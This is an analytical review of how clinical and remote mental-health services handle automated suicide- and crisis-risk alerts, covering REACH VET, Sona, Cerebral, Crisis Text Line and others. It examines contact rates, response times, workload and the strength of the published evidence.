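Hospital wards have more experience with sensor alarms. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* (Shaw, Shaw and Janes, 2026) reviewed 67 studies of wearable devices that continuously monitor patients' heart rate, breathing and other vital signs. Of the 48 studies that looked at alerts, 30 reported mainly negative effects, 14 mainly positive and four mixed. False alarms interrupted nurses, and some nurses began to ignore alarms, including ones that could have meant a patient was deteriorating. Some teams switched alarms off, or never switched them on, because earlier experience had worn staff out.

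In the same review, 33 of 39 studies reported that the devices helped staff recognise deterioration earlier, in some cases detecting sepsis five to nine hours sooner. A monitor can therefore be effective even when its alarms exhaust the staff who answer them. Shaw and colleagues attribute much of the difference between wards to how staff managed the alerts. Some sites cut the number of alerts by more than 90%, for instance by requiring an abnormal reading to last a while before the alarm went off. The devices mostly added work where nurses also continued their manual rounds.

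The count of 30 in 48 is weak evidence of how often alerts do harm. Shaw and colleagues did not assess the quality of the studies, which is normal for a review that maps a field, so a pilot with 20 patients counts as much as a large evaluation. Their search figures are also inconsistent. They assessed 119 reports in full and excluded 78, which leaves 41, but they list 67 as included.

Hospital alarms are most comparable to mental-health alerts from bedroom sensors on psychiatric wards. Heart-rate alarms are often false because the patient moved or the sensor slipped, and better filtering can remove many of these. This filtering will not help a model that forecasts suicide, because its false alerts occur mainly because suicide is rare.

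### Eight alerts per clinician in Boston

Alerts are easier for staff to handle when there are few of them. *Timely Interventions for Children with ADHD through Web-Based Monitoring Algorithms* (Oppenheimer, Ojo and colleagues, 2019) describes a system at Boston Children's Hospital that sent parents a monthly questionnaire about their child's attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder (ADHD). A fixed rule raised an alert if the parent reported that the child's aggression or thoughts of hurting self or others had worsened, or that the child was much worse overall since treatment began or last changed.

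Between October 2014 and December 2015, 146 of 1,738 questionnaires (8%) raised an alert. The alerts went to 18 clinicians, an average of about eight each. The researchers set aside 35 alerts, mostly because the clinician already knew about the problem. For 82 of the other 111, the clinician asked a nurse to call the family. Nurses reached 68 families, and 31 of those calls led to a change in the child's care before the next appointment. Only three of the 68 parents told the nurse they had not seen their child's symptoms worsen.

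These are good results for an alert system, partly because of its threshold. The rule raised no alert for symptoms that were present but stable, so a child who had talked about self-harm every month for a year could go unflagged. The experts who wrote the rule chose this deliberately, with advice from clinicians, and it probably avoided many calls about problems that staff already knew about. It also means we cannot use the 4% of families who reported no worsening to estimate how many children the rule missed.

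The median time from alert to follow-up was two days, including weekends. Follow-up meant any response the clinical team recorded, including a decision not to call, so the figure is closer to time to acknowledgement than time to contact. Two days may be fine for worsening hyperactivity but is a long wait for new thoughts of self-harm, and Oppenheimer and colleagues do not give a separate time for alerts about such thoughts. Support staff also forwarded each alert manually to the nurses and the clinician, so the study tested alerts combined with a person making sure that somebody saw them.

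The study had no control group, and some of the 31 families might have rung the clinic themselves that week. Fewer than half of the registered families completed even one questionnaire, and a higher response rate would have meant more alerts for the same nurses.

### A fortnightly list in Birmingham

A team from the company Koa Health, several universities and the Birmingham and Solihull mental health trust in England limited staff workload differently, by using a list of fixed length. In *Machine learning model to predict mental health crises from electronic health records*, Garriga, Mas and colleagues (2022) built a model that estimates a patient's risk of a crisis in the next 28 days. A crisis here means that a patient urgently needs emergency assessment, home treatment or a hospital bed, so crises are much more common than suicide attempts. They trained the model on the records of 17,122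 patients between 2012 and 2018. All of these patients had been in crisis before, and the model cannot predict a first crisis.

From November 2018 to May 2019, four community teams with 60 clinicians, mostly nurses, each received a list of their 25 highest-risk patients every two weeks. The list included risk scores and relevant notes. For each patient, a clinician used one form to rate the risk and record what the team would do, then filled in a second form a week later. Clinicians returned the first form for 935 of 1,011 cases.

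| Answer to "have you taken or do you intend to take any action?" | Cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, by telephone | 43 | 5% |
| Yes, in person | 71 | 8% |
| No, contact made in the last seven days | 144 | 15% |
| No, risk already being managed | 613 | 65% |
| No, do not agree with the assessment | 65 | 7% |

The list therefore led to about three planned contacts for every 25 names. According to Garriga and colleagues, the teams would not otherwise have attended to these patients. The study did not record how long the other 22 reviews took, so it is unclear whether the contacts justified the time spent. With two names or fewer per clinician each fortnight, the burden was probably light.

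Garriga and colleagues report that staff found the predictions useful in 64% of cases. That figure is a share of answers, because a clinician could tick more than one benefit on the second form. Clinicians ticked "not useful" on 340 of 856 forms, so they found the predictions useful in about 60% of cases. "Not useful" made up 71% of answers in one team and 25% to 29% in each of the other three, and the researchers could not find out why. With so much variation between teams, the average is a poor guide to what another team would think.

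### Does 7% disagreement mean the model was right?

The Birmingham form offered "Do not agree" as one of five answers to a question about action. A clinician who thought the score far too high, but was already seeing the patient every week, could truthfully answer that the team was managing the risk. The low rate of disagreement may therefore not show that the model was accurate or that staff deferred to it.

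The risk ratings suggest that this happened often. Staff rated 38% of the listed patients as low risk, 44% as medium and only 13% as high or imminent risk. Another 6% were already in crisis. Even if every recorded disagreement concerned a low-risk patient, staff rated at least 286 patients, or three in ten, as low risk without recording any disagreement.

These ratings are some evidence against deference, since a clinician who simply followed the software would probably not call so many of its top 25 patients low risk. But a low rating doesn't necessarily contradict the model. A clinician could accept that these were the 25 patients on the caseload most likely to have a crisis and still expect most of them to get through the month without one. When Garriga and colleagues tested the model on past records, it detected 58% of coming crises at a specificity of 85%, and crises followed 4% of all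 predictions, flagged or not. By Bayes' rule, about 14% of the flags at that threshold would be correct. The proportion should be higher among the top 25 patients, but many of them would still not have a crisis that month.

Staff are more likely to have deferred when they decided to do nothing new. "Already being managed" is the easiest answer on the form, and nobody checked whether the existing plan was adequate. The researchers could have compared the answers with later crises, but a correct prediction would look wrong if the team acted on it and prevented the crisis. In 19% of answers, staff said the model helped them try to prevent a crisis. Garriga and colleagues note that to observe what would have happened otherwise, staff would have had to ignore the warnings, which the researchers considered unethical.

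A team could measure how far the software moves its judgement by rating its patients before seeing the list. It could also slip a few randomly chosen patients into the list of 25. If staff still disagreed with only 7% of those selections, they would be deferring to the software. A randomised comparison of teams with and without the list would be better still, and ethically no worse than when no team had the list.

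### From flag to contact in the US veterans' programme

The largest working system is REACH VET, which the US Department of Veterans Affairs (VA) began nationally in 2017. Once a month, a model scores every patient who has used VA health care in the past two years and flags the top 0.1% at each facility. McCarthy's *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention* describes the steps that follow. A coordinator at the facility opens a dashboard, identifies and notifies the clinician who knows the veteran best, and records the notification. The clinician then re-evaluates the veteran's care, considers changes such as a safety plan or closer follow-up, contacts the veteran, and records each step. VA policy gives the clinician two weeks and does not require a particular treatment.

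The VA tracks each step separately, which few services do. The last row of the table is the share of veterans whom staff tried to reach, multiplied by the share of attempts that succeeded.

| Share of flagged veterans | March 2017 | December 2018 | September 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator acknowledged the flag | 87% | 98% | 100% |
| Clinician acknowledged the flag | 51% | 91% | 99% |
| Clinician re-evaluated care | 46% | 88% | 99% |
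| Staff attempted outreach | 43% | 86% | 99% |
| Staff made contact | 32% | 61% | 88% |

In December 2018, the coordinators' figure was 98%, although staff had not reached about four in ten of the veterans. The improvement by 2021 came with a national target of 95% for each task and monthly reports to regional managers. According to *Learning health systems*, the VA also compared its standard support with individual coaching for facilities that had fallen behind.

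The figures do not measure how carefully staff did the work. Clinicians document each re-evaluation on a standard template, and a hurried review counts as complete just as a thorough one does. Successful outreach rose from 71% of attempts to 89%, which could mean that staff tried harder or that they defined success more loosely.

The number of flags is small by design. In December 2018 the model flagged 6,624 veterans across 141 facilities, about 47 per facility or roughly two per working day. As in the Kaiser Permanente calculation, most flags were repeats. In the 22 months from March 2017, 40,816 veterans entered the top tier for the first time, fewer than 1,900 a month, so more than two in three flagged veterans had been flagged before. For those veterans, the clinician decides whether another call is worthwhile.

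*Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration's REACH VET* reports that 98.1% of the VA patients who died by suicide were not on this short list, so the programme can reach only about one in fifty of those who die, however well clinicians respond. The positive predictive value for suicide was 0.05%, or three or four deaths among the roughly 6,800 patients on a monthly list.

### Why flagged veterans would have improved anyway

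McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment*, compared the six months after a veteran was flagged with the six months before. Psychiatric admissions fell by an average of 0.77 per veteran, but that comparison on its own would have greatly overstated the programme's effect.

But the model flags people when their records look worst, and recent care is part of the score. Many of them will improve even without intervention, an effect called regression to the mean. To measure this, the researchers ran the same model on records from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed, and identified the veterans it would have flagged. They also followed patients between the top 0.1% and the top 0.3% of risk in both periods, whom the programme never flagged.

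| Average change in psychiatric admissions per veteran | Top 0.1% | Next tier | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014–2015, no programme | −0.72 | −0.57 | −0.16 |
| 2017–2018, with the programme | −0.77 | −0.55 | −0.22 |

Most of the fall happened without any programme. The reduction attributed to REACH VET is the gap between the two differences, about 0.06 admissions per veteran, or 0.08 after adjustment for age and sex. This method is called triple differences because it compares before with after, flagged with unflagged veterans, and one era with another.

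Using the same method, McCarthy and colleagues found other modest improvements. Per 100 flagged veterans over six months, there were about 31 more completed outpatient appointments and three fewer days with an emergency visit. Among those with no recent safety plan, the share who received one rose by about 8 percentage points. The number of outpatient mental-health visits did not clearly change.

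The best-known result, a fall of 5 percentage points in the share of veterans with a recorded suicide attempt, is less certain than it appears. Before adjustment for age and sex, the fall was 2 points. It is odd that this adjustment more than doubled the effect when the comparison already follows the same people over time, and the size of the estimate may depend on the statistical model. The data are also incomplete. McCarthy notes that staff reports capture only about one in three suicides among veterans in VA care, and reports of non-fatal attempts could have similar gaps. However, clinicians who watch a patient more closely should hear about more attempts, which would make the true benefit larger than the recorded one.

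Triple differences also assume that anything else that changed between the two periods affected both tiers equally. If the VA was improving care for its highest-risk patients in other ways during those years, the estimated effect of REACH VET would include those improvements. For most outcomes apart from appointments, the groups were already following slightly different trends before anyone was flagged, although McCarthy and colleagues describe the differences as close to zero. They also could not separate the effects of the programme's parts, so the improvements might have come from the flag, the re-evaluation or simply a phone call from someone the veteran knew.

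### No clear effect on deaths

In a later study, *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025) followed more veterans for longer, with 266,246 observations and up to two years of follow-up. Veterans in the top tier died by suicide at 1.58 times the rate of those in the next tier before the programme, and at 1.46 times the rate with it. Dividing 1.46 by 1.58 gives a hazard ratio of 0.92, and a ratio below 1 favours the programme.

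| Follow-up | Hazard ratio for suicide | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 1.18 | 0.83–1.69 |
| 12 months | 1.25 | 0.94–1.67 |
| 24 months | 0.92 | 0.68–1.24 |

All three intervals include 1, so the study found no association between the programme and suicide deaths. This does not rule out an effect, since the two-year interval runs from a 32% fall to a 24% rise. Dent and colleagues calculate that they would need about 1.4 million patients to detect a 10% difference over a year, more than five times as many observations as they had. Even the VA would struggle to collect that many, and a single clinic could not judge its alerts by counting deaths.

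The programme might reduce suicide attempts but not deaths because the two groups of patients differ. Dent and colleagues point out that people who die by suicide are more often older, male and physically ill than people who survive an attempt, so the programme may help one group more than the other. The explanation from Birmingham could also apply, because flagged veterans had been in and out of hospital and most were presumably already known to mental-health staff, who would learn little from a flag. If the fall in attempts is partly a statistical artefact, there is less of a difference to explain.

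### A new model, and no audit of workload

These findings all concern the original REACH VET model, which used 61 variables. The VA switched to version 2.0 in June 2025. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients* describes a model built with 650 predictors and data from more than 7 million veterans. It identifies cases better, and the people it flags account for more of the total risk. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the new version counts military sexual trauma and intimate partner violence as risk factors and no longer uses race or ethnicity. The changes followed criticism that the first version overlooked women, who made up only 7% of the veterans it flagged in 2017 and 2018.

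There seems to be no published evaluation yet of how clinicians respond to version 2.0 or what happens to the veterans it flags. If the VA keeps the top 0.1% rule, a better model will change who is on the list without making it longer. Clinicians may also receive alerts from other software. The VA's 2024 inventory includes three more tools that look for veterans at high risk of suicide, one of them by searching clinical notes (Government Executive, 2025). More than one tool could flag the same veteran.

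The published evaluations of REACH VET report how many tasks staff completed, but not how many hours the tasks took. A workload audit would need to record the time per review and the number of flags each clinician receives from all sources, and to check whether the twentieth re-evaluation of the month is as careful as the first. Staff describe alert fatigue more directly in interviews, but interviews cannot quantify it.

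Research on younger patients is further behind. *Machine Learning Models for Predicting Mental Health Crises in Adolescents*, the review that found no study of alert burden, covered only five studies, all of which tested models on past records. None of the models had been used in live care. The model that was best at ranking patients by risk predicted which young people would return to hospital after a suicidal crisis. At its chosen threshold, it identified 80% of those who returned, with about 16 false alerts for each true one. A service that kept alert records could use them to find out how long a community team would keep reading such alerts carefully.

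## Remote services: from alert to contact with the patient

The clinicians who follow up REACH VET flags usually know the veteran, and by 2021 staff were reaching 88% of flagged veterans. A chatbot company or text line may have only a person's phone number, and its staff have usually never spoken to that person. Remote services often publish how quickly their staff respond to an alert, but less often how many people they reach.

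### The Sona study

Glasner and colleagues tested Sona's alert protocol in 2026 on two groups of American adults recruited through websites that pay people to take part in research. Before the questionnaire, the app told participants that a clinician might contact them if their answers raised a safety concern.

In the first phase, in April, 624 people completed the PHQ-9, and 81 (13%) raised an alert with their answer to item 9. Clinicians began outreach after a mean of 11.2 minutes (median 5.4). They reached 25 of the 81 (31%). Of these, 22 agreed to answer the ASQ, and seven screened positive, none with current thoughts of suicide. The team emailed crisis resources to the other 56 people, and two replied.

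For the second phase, in July, the team recruited only people with at least mild symptoms of depression or anxiety. It also added the conversation classifier, and clinicians could now send text messages. Over 30 days, 172 of the 650 participants triggered 284 alerts, 234 through item 9 and 50 through conversations, which brought the total for both phases to 365. Clinicians reached 73 of the 172 people (42.4%) and completed 71 assessments with 53 of them. Thirty assessments were negative, 40 were positive without current thoughts of suicide, and one was acute.

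Text messages may have contributed to the rise from 31% to 42.4%, but their effect is hard to isolate. In phase 2, 28 of the 98 successful outreach attempts were by text. However, phase 2 participants who raised an alert raised 1.7 on average, so clinicians had more chances to reach each of them. Per alert, clinicians succeeded 35% of the time in phase 2, barely more than in phase 1. The two groups also differed in how unwell they were.

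### How far the eleven-minute average holds

Outreach in phase 2 began after an average of 11.5 minutes, but that figure covers only 91 of the 284 alerts. Glasner and colleagues could not calculate a time for the other 193 and do not explain why, although they say that clinicians fully documented the outreach attempts for every alert. If outreach for those 193 alerts had begun after an hour on average, the overall mean would be about 44 minutes. The phase 1 average is more reliable because it covers all 81 alerts.

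Both averages also depend on when people could raise an alert. In phase 1, the app gave the questionnaire only on weekdays between 8 a.m. and 7:30 p.m. Eastern time, when clinicians were on duty. In phase 2, clinicians worked around the clock on five days a week, and the app again timed the questionnaire to match. But the team could not control when people talked to the chatbot, and eight of the 50 conversational alerts (16%) came at a weekend, compared with three of the 234 questionnaire alerts (1.3%).

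Glasner and colleagues do not report how long the 11 weekend alerts waited. The longest recorded wait for any alert was 58 minutes, so either someone answered the weekend alerts within that time or their waits were not recorded. A service open to the public would have many more weekend alerts, because its users would not be following a study timetable.

The authors work for Sona's developer, Pelago, which has a commercial interest in the result. *Building safety into mental health AI*, a page by Glasner on Pelago's website, gives the 13% and the 11 minutes from phase 1 but not the 31%. It also says that Sona screens conversations "in real time". The chatbot could respond to a disclosure immediately, but in the study the classifier alerted staff only after the conversation had ended. The journal article reports the results more fully and includes the low contact rates in its abstract.

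### The people whom clinicians did not reach

The one person with an acute result had first triggered an alert at the start of phase 2, when clinicians tried to make contact by telephone, email and text message without success. About 30 days later, a follow-up questionnaire triggered another alert. The person did not answer the phone but replied to text messages, reported current suicidal thoughts and concrete plans, and declined to make a safety plan. The clinician could not reach the emergency contact and asked the county crisis service for a welfare check. Police found the person, who denied any suicidal intent and did not go to hospital.

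Nobody knows whether this person was already in danger when the first alert came, but the case is a reason for caution about the study's low rate of acute risk. Across both phases, one of the 75 people who completed the ASQ had an acute result (95% interval 0.03% to 7.2%). That figure excludes everyone who never replied. Some of those people may have been avoiding the clinicians, as Glasner and colleagues acknowledge, and their risk could be higher or lower than that of the people who answered.

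Of the people whom clinicians never reached, 48 of 56 in phase 1 and 55 of 99 in phase 2 had at least one more conversation with the chatbot, Sona, after their alert. These 103 people had 990 further conversations in total. The service therefore had a way to communicate, through the app, with about two-thirds of the people who had not responded to its clinicians.

Glasner and colleagues suggest that future studies try asking follow-up questions in the chat. This seems worth testing, especially because the person with the acute result answered texts but not calls. The risk is that people learn not to disclose suicidal thoughts. Participants knew certain answers could lead to a phone call, and the researchers think some may have hidden such thoughts for that reason.

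Another route is through a therapist the person already sees. Of the people clinicians reached, 72% in phase 1 and 60% in phase 2 said they were already receiving mental-health care. Glasner and colleagues think involving the existing provider, when it is safe, may be better than calling emergency services.

The team also interviewed seven phase 2 participants about the outreach, paying each $50. They generally liked it, including some who felt they had not needed it. One said the call "made me respect the app more". Several were surprised that a person had contacted them, even though some remembered the notice in the app. One felt uncomfortable giving an unexpected caller the phone numbers of emergency contacts. The participants' suggestions included a separate page at sign-up to explain that staff might call, and an estimate of how soon.

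Some patients might not have answered because they were not expecting a call, and many people ignore unknown numbers. The interviews cannot confirm this because they included only people whom clinicians had reached. Interviewing a few of the 155 people they never reached would be more useful, although those people would be harder to recruit.

### What the classifier test left out

Sona's classifier flagged all 58 crisis dialogues in its test and raised two false alerts on the 309 others. With so few crisis dialogues, the 95% interval for its sensitivity runs from 93.8% to 100%. The dialogues came from CRADLE-Dialogue, a set of 600 that clinicians labelled. Byun, Lott and colleagues (2026) created the set because most earlier tests used single pieces of text. In *Expert-Level Crisis Detection in Mental Health Conversations*, they found that current models did significantly worse on conversations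 with several turns, where signs of risk emerge gradually.

The two results for Sona cover 367 dialogues, and the crisis dialogues among them may have been the easiest to recognise. *CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025), an earlier benchmark from the same group, defined active suicidal thoughts as those with explicit intent, a method or preparation, and counted a wish to be dead without any of these as passive. If the Sona dialogues follow the same definition, the sensitivity figure does not measure how well Sona's classifier detects passive thoughts, although the classifier is supposed to flag any evidence of suicidal thoughts. In the Reddit posts used for *CRADLE Bench*, passive thoughts were more common than active ones, with 81 labels compared with 65.

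In live use, conversational alerts led to completed assessments more often than questionnaire alerts did. Clinicians completed 21 assessments after 50 conversational alerts (42%) and 50 after 234 questionnaire alerts (21%). People who bring up suicide themselves may be more willing to discuss it with a clinician. But there were only 50 conversational alerts, so the true difference could be smaller.

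### Cerebral's message detector

Patients of Cerebral, an American online mental-health company, could write to their care team at any time, and messages about a crisis arrived among thousands about appointments and prescriptions. *Natural language processing system for rapid detection and intervention* (Swaminathan, López and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector that the company ran in October 2022. A filter first discarded messages that contained none of 275 words and phrases common in crisis messages. A simple statistical model then scored the rest, and the software posted the likely crises in a chat channel for crisis specialists.

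Patients sent 102,471 messages that month, and about 0.55% were true crises, the same base rate as in the earlier worked example. The detector's positive predictive value was 0.66. Swaminathan and colleagues do not give the number of alerts, but their figures imply roughly 790 (about 25 a day), some 270 of them false. A "true crisis" included domestic violence, self-harm and threats to others as well as suicidal thoughts, and specialists also counted ambiguous messages such as "I need help". So 66% of alerts deserved a specialist's attention, but the share from people in immediate danger must be lower.

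The reported sensitivity of 97.5% is less certain, because the researchers learned of a missed crisis only if support staff noticed the message and passed it on. Their counts also conflict. One table lists 28 crisis messages among those the filter discarded, while the error analysis mentions four.

Specialists' labels are also an imperfect standard. In *A machine learning approach to identifying suicide risk*, Broadbent, Medina Grespan and colleagues (2023) tested a model on conversations from 2020 and 2021 at SafeUT, a text-based crisis service. In 32 test conversations, the counsellor had recorded a higher risk than the model did. Four reviewers reread these conversations and agreed with the model's lower rating in 15. But the counsellors could also see a client's earlier use of the service, so some may have had good reasons for their higher ratings.

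Cerebral's best-known result is the time saved. Over the month, the daily median time from a patient's message to triage ranged from 8 to 13 minutes. An internal analysis had put the average response time before the detector at more than nine hours. The 8 to 13 minutes consisted of two stages:

| Stage | Daily median |
|---|---|
| From the patient's message to the post in the staff channel | 8–11 minutes |
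| From the post to triage by a specialist | 0–1 minute |

Nearly all the remaining delay came before any specialist could see the message. The software checked for new messages every ten minutes, so a message would wait about five minutes on average for the next check. Processing presumably caused the rest of that delay. Checking every minute would have saved more time than hiring more specialists.

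The comparison with nine hours leaves the size of the time saving uncertain. The study had no control group, and Swaminathan and colleagues do not say whether staffing or procedures had changed in the meantime. They also compare an earlier mean with a later median, and a few messages left overnight can raise a mean by hours while barely moving a median. The earlier figure seems to cover responses to chat messages in general. Even so, the detector very probably saved a lot of time, since a crisis message can easily go unnoticed in an unsorted inbox until the next day.

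Triage here meant pressing a button to mark an alert as "appropriately flagged" or "inappropriately flagged". This step combines acknowledgement with a quick review but doesn't involve contacting the patient. A minute is long enough to read a short message but not much of the patient's record. Swaminathan and colleagues don't report when anyone replied to the patient, or how many patients staff reached. Medical Xpress (2024) nevertheless described the result as a cut in "patient wait times" from 10 hours to under 10 minutes.

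### When the person is already waiting for a reply

On a crisis text line, contact is easier because the person has just written in and is expecting an answer. The software is mainly used to set the order in which people are answered. Crisis Text Line, an American charity whose volunteers counsel people by text message, has set this order in several ways since it opened in 2013. At first, counsellors read all the waiting messages and chose the most urgent by instinct, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Using data to help people in distress get help faster*. The charity then moved messages containing words such as "die" and "suicide" to the front. This worked fairly well, its founder says in the Mack Institute's *This Nonprofit Is Using AI to Power 24/7 Counseling*, but the software also moved up people who had written that they were not suicidal.

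Crisis Text Line's *Embracing AI to Save Lives* (2017) reports that machine learning produced 52% fewer false alarms and 13% fewer misses than the first version in a test on more than 45,000 conversations. A later model identified 86% of people at severe, imminent risk from their opening messages, according to Crisis Text Line's *Detecting Crisis* (about 2018). People whom the model misses stay in the queue but wait longer, whereas people whom Sona's classifier misses may never hear from a clinician.

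The charity's figures for waiting times are hard to reconcile. In *Detecting Crisis*, it says it is "positioned" to serve 94% of high-risk texters in under five minutes, which sounds more like a capability than a measured result. Swaminathan and colleagues cite other figures from the charity, in which the median wait for high-risk texters fell from 8 minutes to 3, but a quarter still waited 11 minutes or more, compared with 35 minutes or more before. The 94% figure and these waits cannot both describe the same period. An interview in Caring Magazine gives an average wait of 39 seconds for high-risk texters during a surge after the 2016 American election. All these numbers come from the charity and predate today's language models, and none comes from a controlled comparison.

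Moving some people forward in a queue normally makes others wait longer, but The Chronicle of Philanthropy reports that waits also fell for the other texters, probably because counsellors no longer spent time reading the whole queue. An algorithm can benefit everyone if it replaces this reading, but not if it only changes the order.

The counsellor must still assess the person after the software has set the order. *Text Psychometrics* describes the charity's procedure, in which the counsellor asks about suicidal thoughts, then plans, then access to means, and then whether the person might act within 48 hours. If the risk seems high, a supervisor joins and may call emergency services if the person is in immediate danger and cannot agree on a safety plan.

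A newer study, *Effectiveness of Hybrid AI and Human Suicide Detection Within Digital Peer Support* (Shukla, Balaji and colleagues, 2026), analysed 169,181 chats from 2024 on Supportiv, an American service in which small groups of users chat anonymously with a trained moderator present. When the software flagged a message from someone who turned out to have active suicidal thoughts, the moderator asked about suicide an average of 71 seconds later. Moderators could respond this quickly, even though more than half of the alerts were false, because they were already in the conversation. The software flagged 14,735 chats in which the moderator found no suicide risk and 12,602 in which the moderator did. Moderators found another 1,799 cases that the software had missed, which they could do only because they were reading the whole chat.

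Moderators referred 5,472 users to crisis care, but only by sending them to a page of links to crisis lines and emergency services. Supportiv collects no identifying information, so its staff could not phone users afterwards to ask whether they had contacted any of these services. All the authors are current or former Supportiv employees.

### Weekly surveys and repeated calls

Research teams that monitor volunteers know more about the people they phone. *Suicide risk and REDCap* (Brenner, Sullan and colleagues, 2026) describes alerts in two trials of mental-health apps and online therapy. Participants answered regular surveys in REDCap, a data-collection program used by many universities for research. An answer above the threshold sent an alert to a licensed clinician. The threshold on item 9 was 2 ("more than half the days"), higher than Sona's 1.

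The first trial had 279 American sailors, of whom 41 raised 55 alerts. Clinicians made contact after 38 of these alerts (69%). The second had 69 veterans with depression or a raised risk of suicide, who raised 200 alerts. Clinicians checked the veterans' earlier answers and records, and decided that 75 alerts needed no call because the risk was stable. They made contact after 89 of the other 125 alerts (71%), which is 45% of all 200.

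Further attempts often reached people whom the first had missed. Clinicians reached a sailor on the first attempt in 18 cases, on the second in 11 and on the third in nine, so each round reached roughly a third of the people not yet contacted. In the veterans' trial, clinicians made a second attempt in only 22 cases and succeeded in 12 of them. They stopped after a single attempt in 30 of the 36 cases where they never made contact. Brenner and colleagues say that this was sometimes because new information had made another call unnecessary, or because the person's voicemail was full and the scores did not suggest imminent danger.

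Most calls to veterans were brief. Of the 89 contacts, clinicians judged one to be at high acute risk, five at intermediate risk and 83 at low risk. They mostly reminded veterans of help already available, partly to avoid interfering with the treatment the trial was testing. Nearly half of the veterans' alerts came in the first three weeks, so a service that enrols many people at once should expect much of the work early.

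Jaroszewski, Bailen and colleagues (2025), in *The Prevalence and Incidence of Suicidal Thoughts and Behavior*, report on a smaller trial of 80 people using a therapy app for body dysmorphic disorder, a distressing preoccupation with perceived flaws in one's appearance. Eleven people raised 12 alerts, and clinicians reached the person within hours in all but one case. Everyone they reached was at low risk. The trial had excluded people with active suicidal thoughts in the previous month. Each participant also had a coach who phoned twice and sent messages, which probably made a call from the team less surprising than a call from Sona.

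### The Rhythms study

Rhythms, a phone app from Health Rhythms, monitors changes in sleep, movement and time spent at home. *The Trifecta of Industry, Academic, and Health System Partnership* (Epperson, Davis and colleagues, 2025) describes a test in which 104 patients of a psychiatric clinic in Colorado each used the app for six weeks. When the sensors picked up a worrying pattern, the app asked the patient to complete questionnaires, and the answers could raise an alert. The company's founders co-wrote the paper.

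The study produced 19 "urgent" alerts, which required up to three phone calls within 24 hours, and two "emergent" ones, which required a phone call within 15 minutes. For an emergent alert, a pager beeped every five minutes until the person on duty acknowledged it. Epperson and colleagues report that staff handled every alert in the time allowed, but they do not give the actual response times or say how many patients staff reached.

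The two emergent alerts were not clearly the most serious. One patient had reported being able to go all day and night without sleep, a possible sign of mania. The other had answered "yes" when asked if they had ever done anything to end their life, which could refer to something years earlier. Neither patient needed an emergency visit. A sample of 104 mostly stable patients over six weeks is too small to test Epperson and colleagues' view that the absence of bad outcomes suggests the alert rules were about right.

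Some patients disliked the warning about calls more than the calls themselves. At first, the app told everyone after each questionnaire that staff might phone. One patient who had left the phone at home worried about missing a call. The team then limited the message to patients who had triggered an alert. Sona's participants had asked for more warning, so a service may do best to explain its calls at sign-up and mention them again only when one is coming.

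### Comparing the services

The table counts alerts over different periods, from a single questionnaire in Sona's first phase to a year at Supportiv.

| Service | Alerts per person | Time to outreach | Share reached | Found at high risk | Hours staffed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sona, phase 1 | 0.13 | Mean 11.2 minutes | 31% of people | 0 of 22 assessed | Weekdays, 8 a.m. to 7:30 p.m. |
| Sona, phase 2 | 0.44 | Mean 11.5 minutes, for 91 of 284 alerts | 42% of people, 35% of alerts | 1 of 71 assessments | 24 hours, five days a week |
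| Cerebral | About 0.02 | Not reported (8–13 minutes to triage) | Not reported | Not reported | Not reported |
| Crisis Text Line | Not reported | Median 3 minutes for high-risk texters | Not reported | Not reported | 24 hours, every day |
| Supportiv | About 0.17 | Mean 71 seconds in active cases | Moderator already in the chat | 38% of confirmed cases | 24 hours, every day |
| REDCap, sailors | 0.20 | Not reported | 69% of outreach cases | 0 of 38 at imminent risk, 18 at increased risk | Business days |
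| REDCap, veterans | 2.9 | Not reported | 71% of outreach cases, 45% of alerts | 1 of 89 | Business days |
| Body dysmorphic disorder app | 0.15 | Within hours in most cases | 11 of 12 alerts | 0 of 11 | Not reported |
| Rhythms | 0.20 | Limit of 15 minutes or 24 hours | Not reported | Not reported | 24 hours, every day |

Speed does not seem to explain the differences in contact. Sona's clinicians started calling within minutes but reached fewer people than the research teams did, although those teams worked only on business days or allowed themselves up to 24 hours. The research teams had a closer relationship with their participants, which may matter more than speed. But the studies also differed in whom they recruited and how severe an answer had to be to raise an alert, so this comparison can only suggest an explanation. A service could test it by randomly assigning some new users to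 a short introductory call, then comparing how many people in each group answer the phone after a later alert.

The share of people rated high-risk also depends on each study's definition. Clinicians put 47% of the sailors they reached at "increased acute risk", but only 7% of the veterans at intermediate or high risk, although the veterans' trial had recruited people with depression or suicidal thoughts. The two trials used different scales, and a clinician choosing between "increased" and "no increased" risk may choose "increased" for someone another clinician would call low-risk. Supportiv's 38% includes users who would not promise to stay safe for the next 24 hours.

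None of these studies reports how many staff hours an alert took, so a manager could use them to estimate how many alerts to expect but not how many reviewers to hire. Sona's protocol can require four phone calls, an email and a record of each attempt for one person who never answers, so people staff can't reach may take more time than those they reach quickly.

Hours of cover also affect how to interpret response times. In the Rhythms study, eight of the 19 urgent alerts came outside working hours, when a central monitoring team took over from the clinic. The REDCap trials had no such team. A sailor who answered a survey on a Friday evening could wait until Monday for a call, or until Tuesday if Monday was a public holiday, and still count as a successful contact.

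## What response-time targets do to the quality of the response

A response-time target can get help to urgent cases sooner, because managers move staff and attention towards whatever the target covers. It can also lead staff to do whatever counts as a response, whether or not it helps anyone. The outcome depends partly on what counts as a response, and services that deal with suicide risk define this very differently.

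### Where the clocks stop

The 988 line measures how long a person waits for a counsellor. Timing starts once the person has chosen a service and 988 has routed the contact there, so the figure excludes time spent in the menu, according to *988 Lifeline Performance Metrics*, a page from SAMHSA, the federal agency that oversees the line. If a local centre does not answer a call within two minutes, or a text or chat within five, the contact moves to a national backup centre, according to Legis1's summary of a July 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress.

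The rerouting rule makes state average waits hard to interpret. In GAO's *National Suicide Prevention Hotline (988 Lifeline) Response Rates by State*, the average time to answer covers only contacts that in-state counsellors answered. A call that waits two minutes and then goes to a backup centre lowers the state's answer rate but does not lengthen its average wait. A state with far too few counsellors can therefore report a short average wait, so comparing states requires both the answer rate and the average wait.

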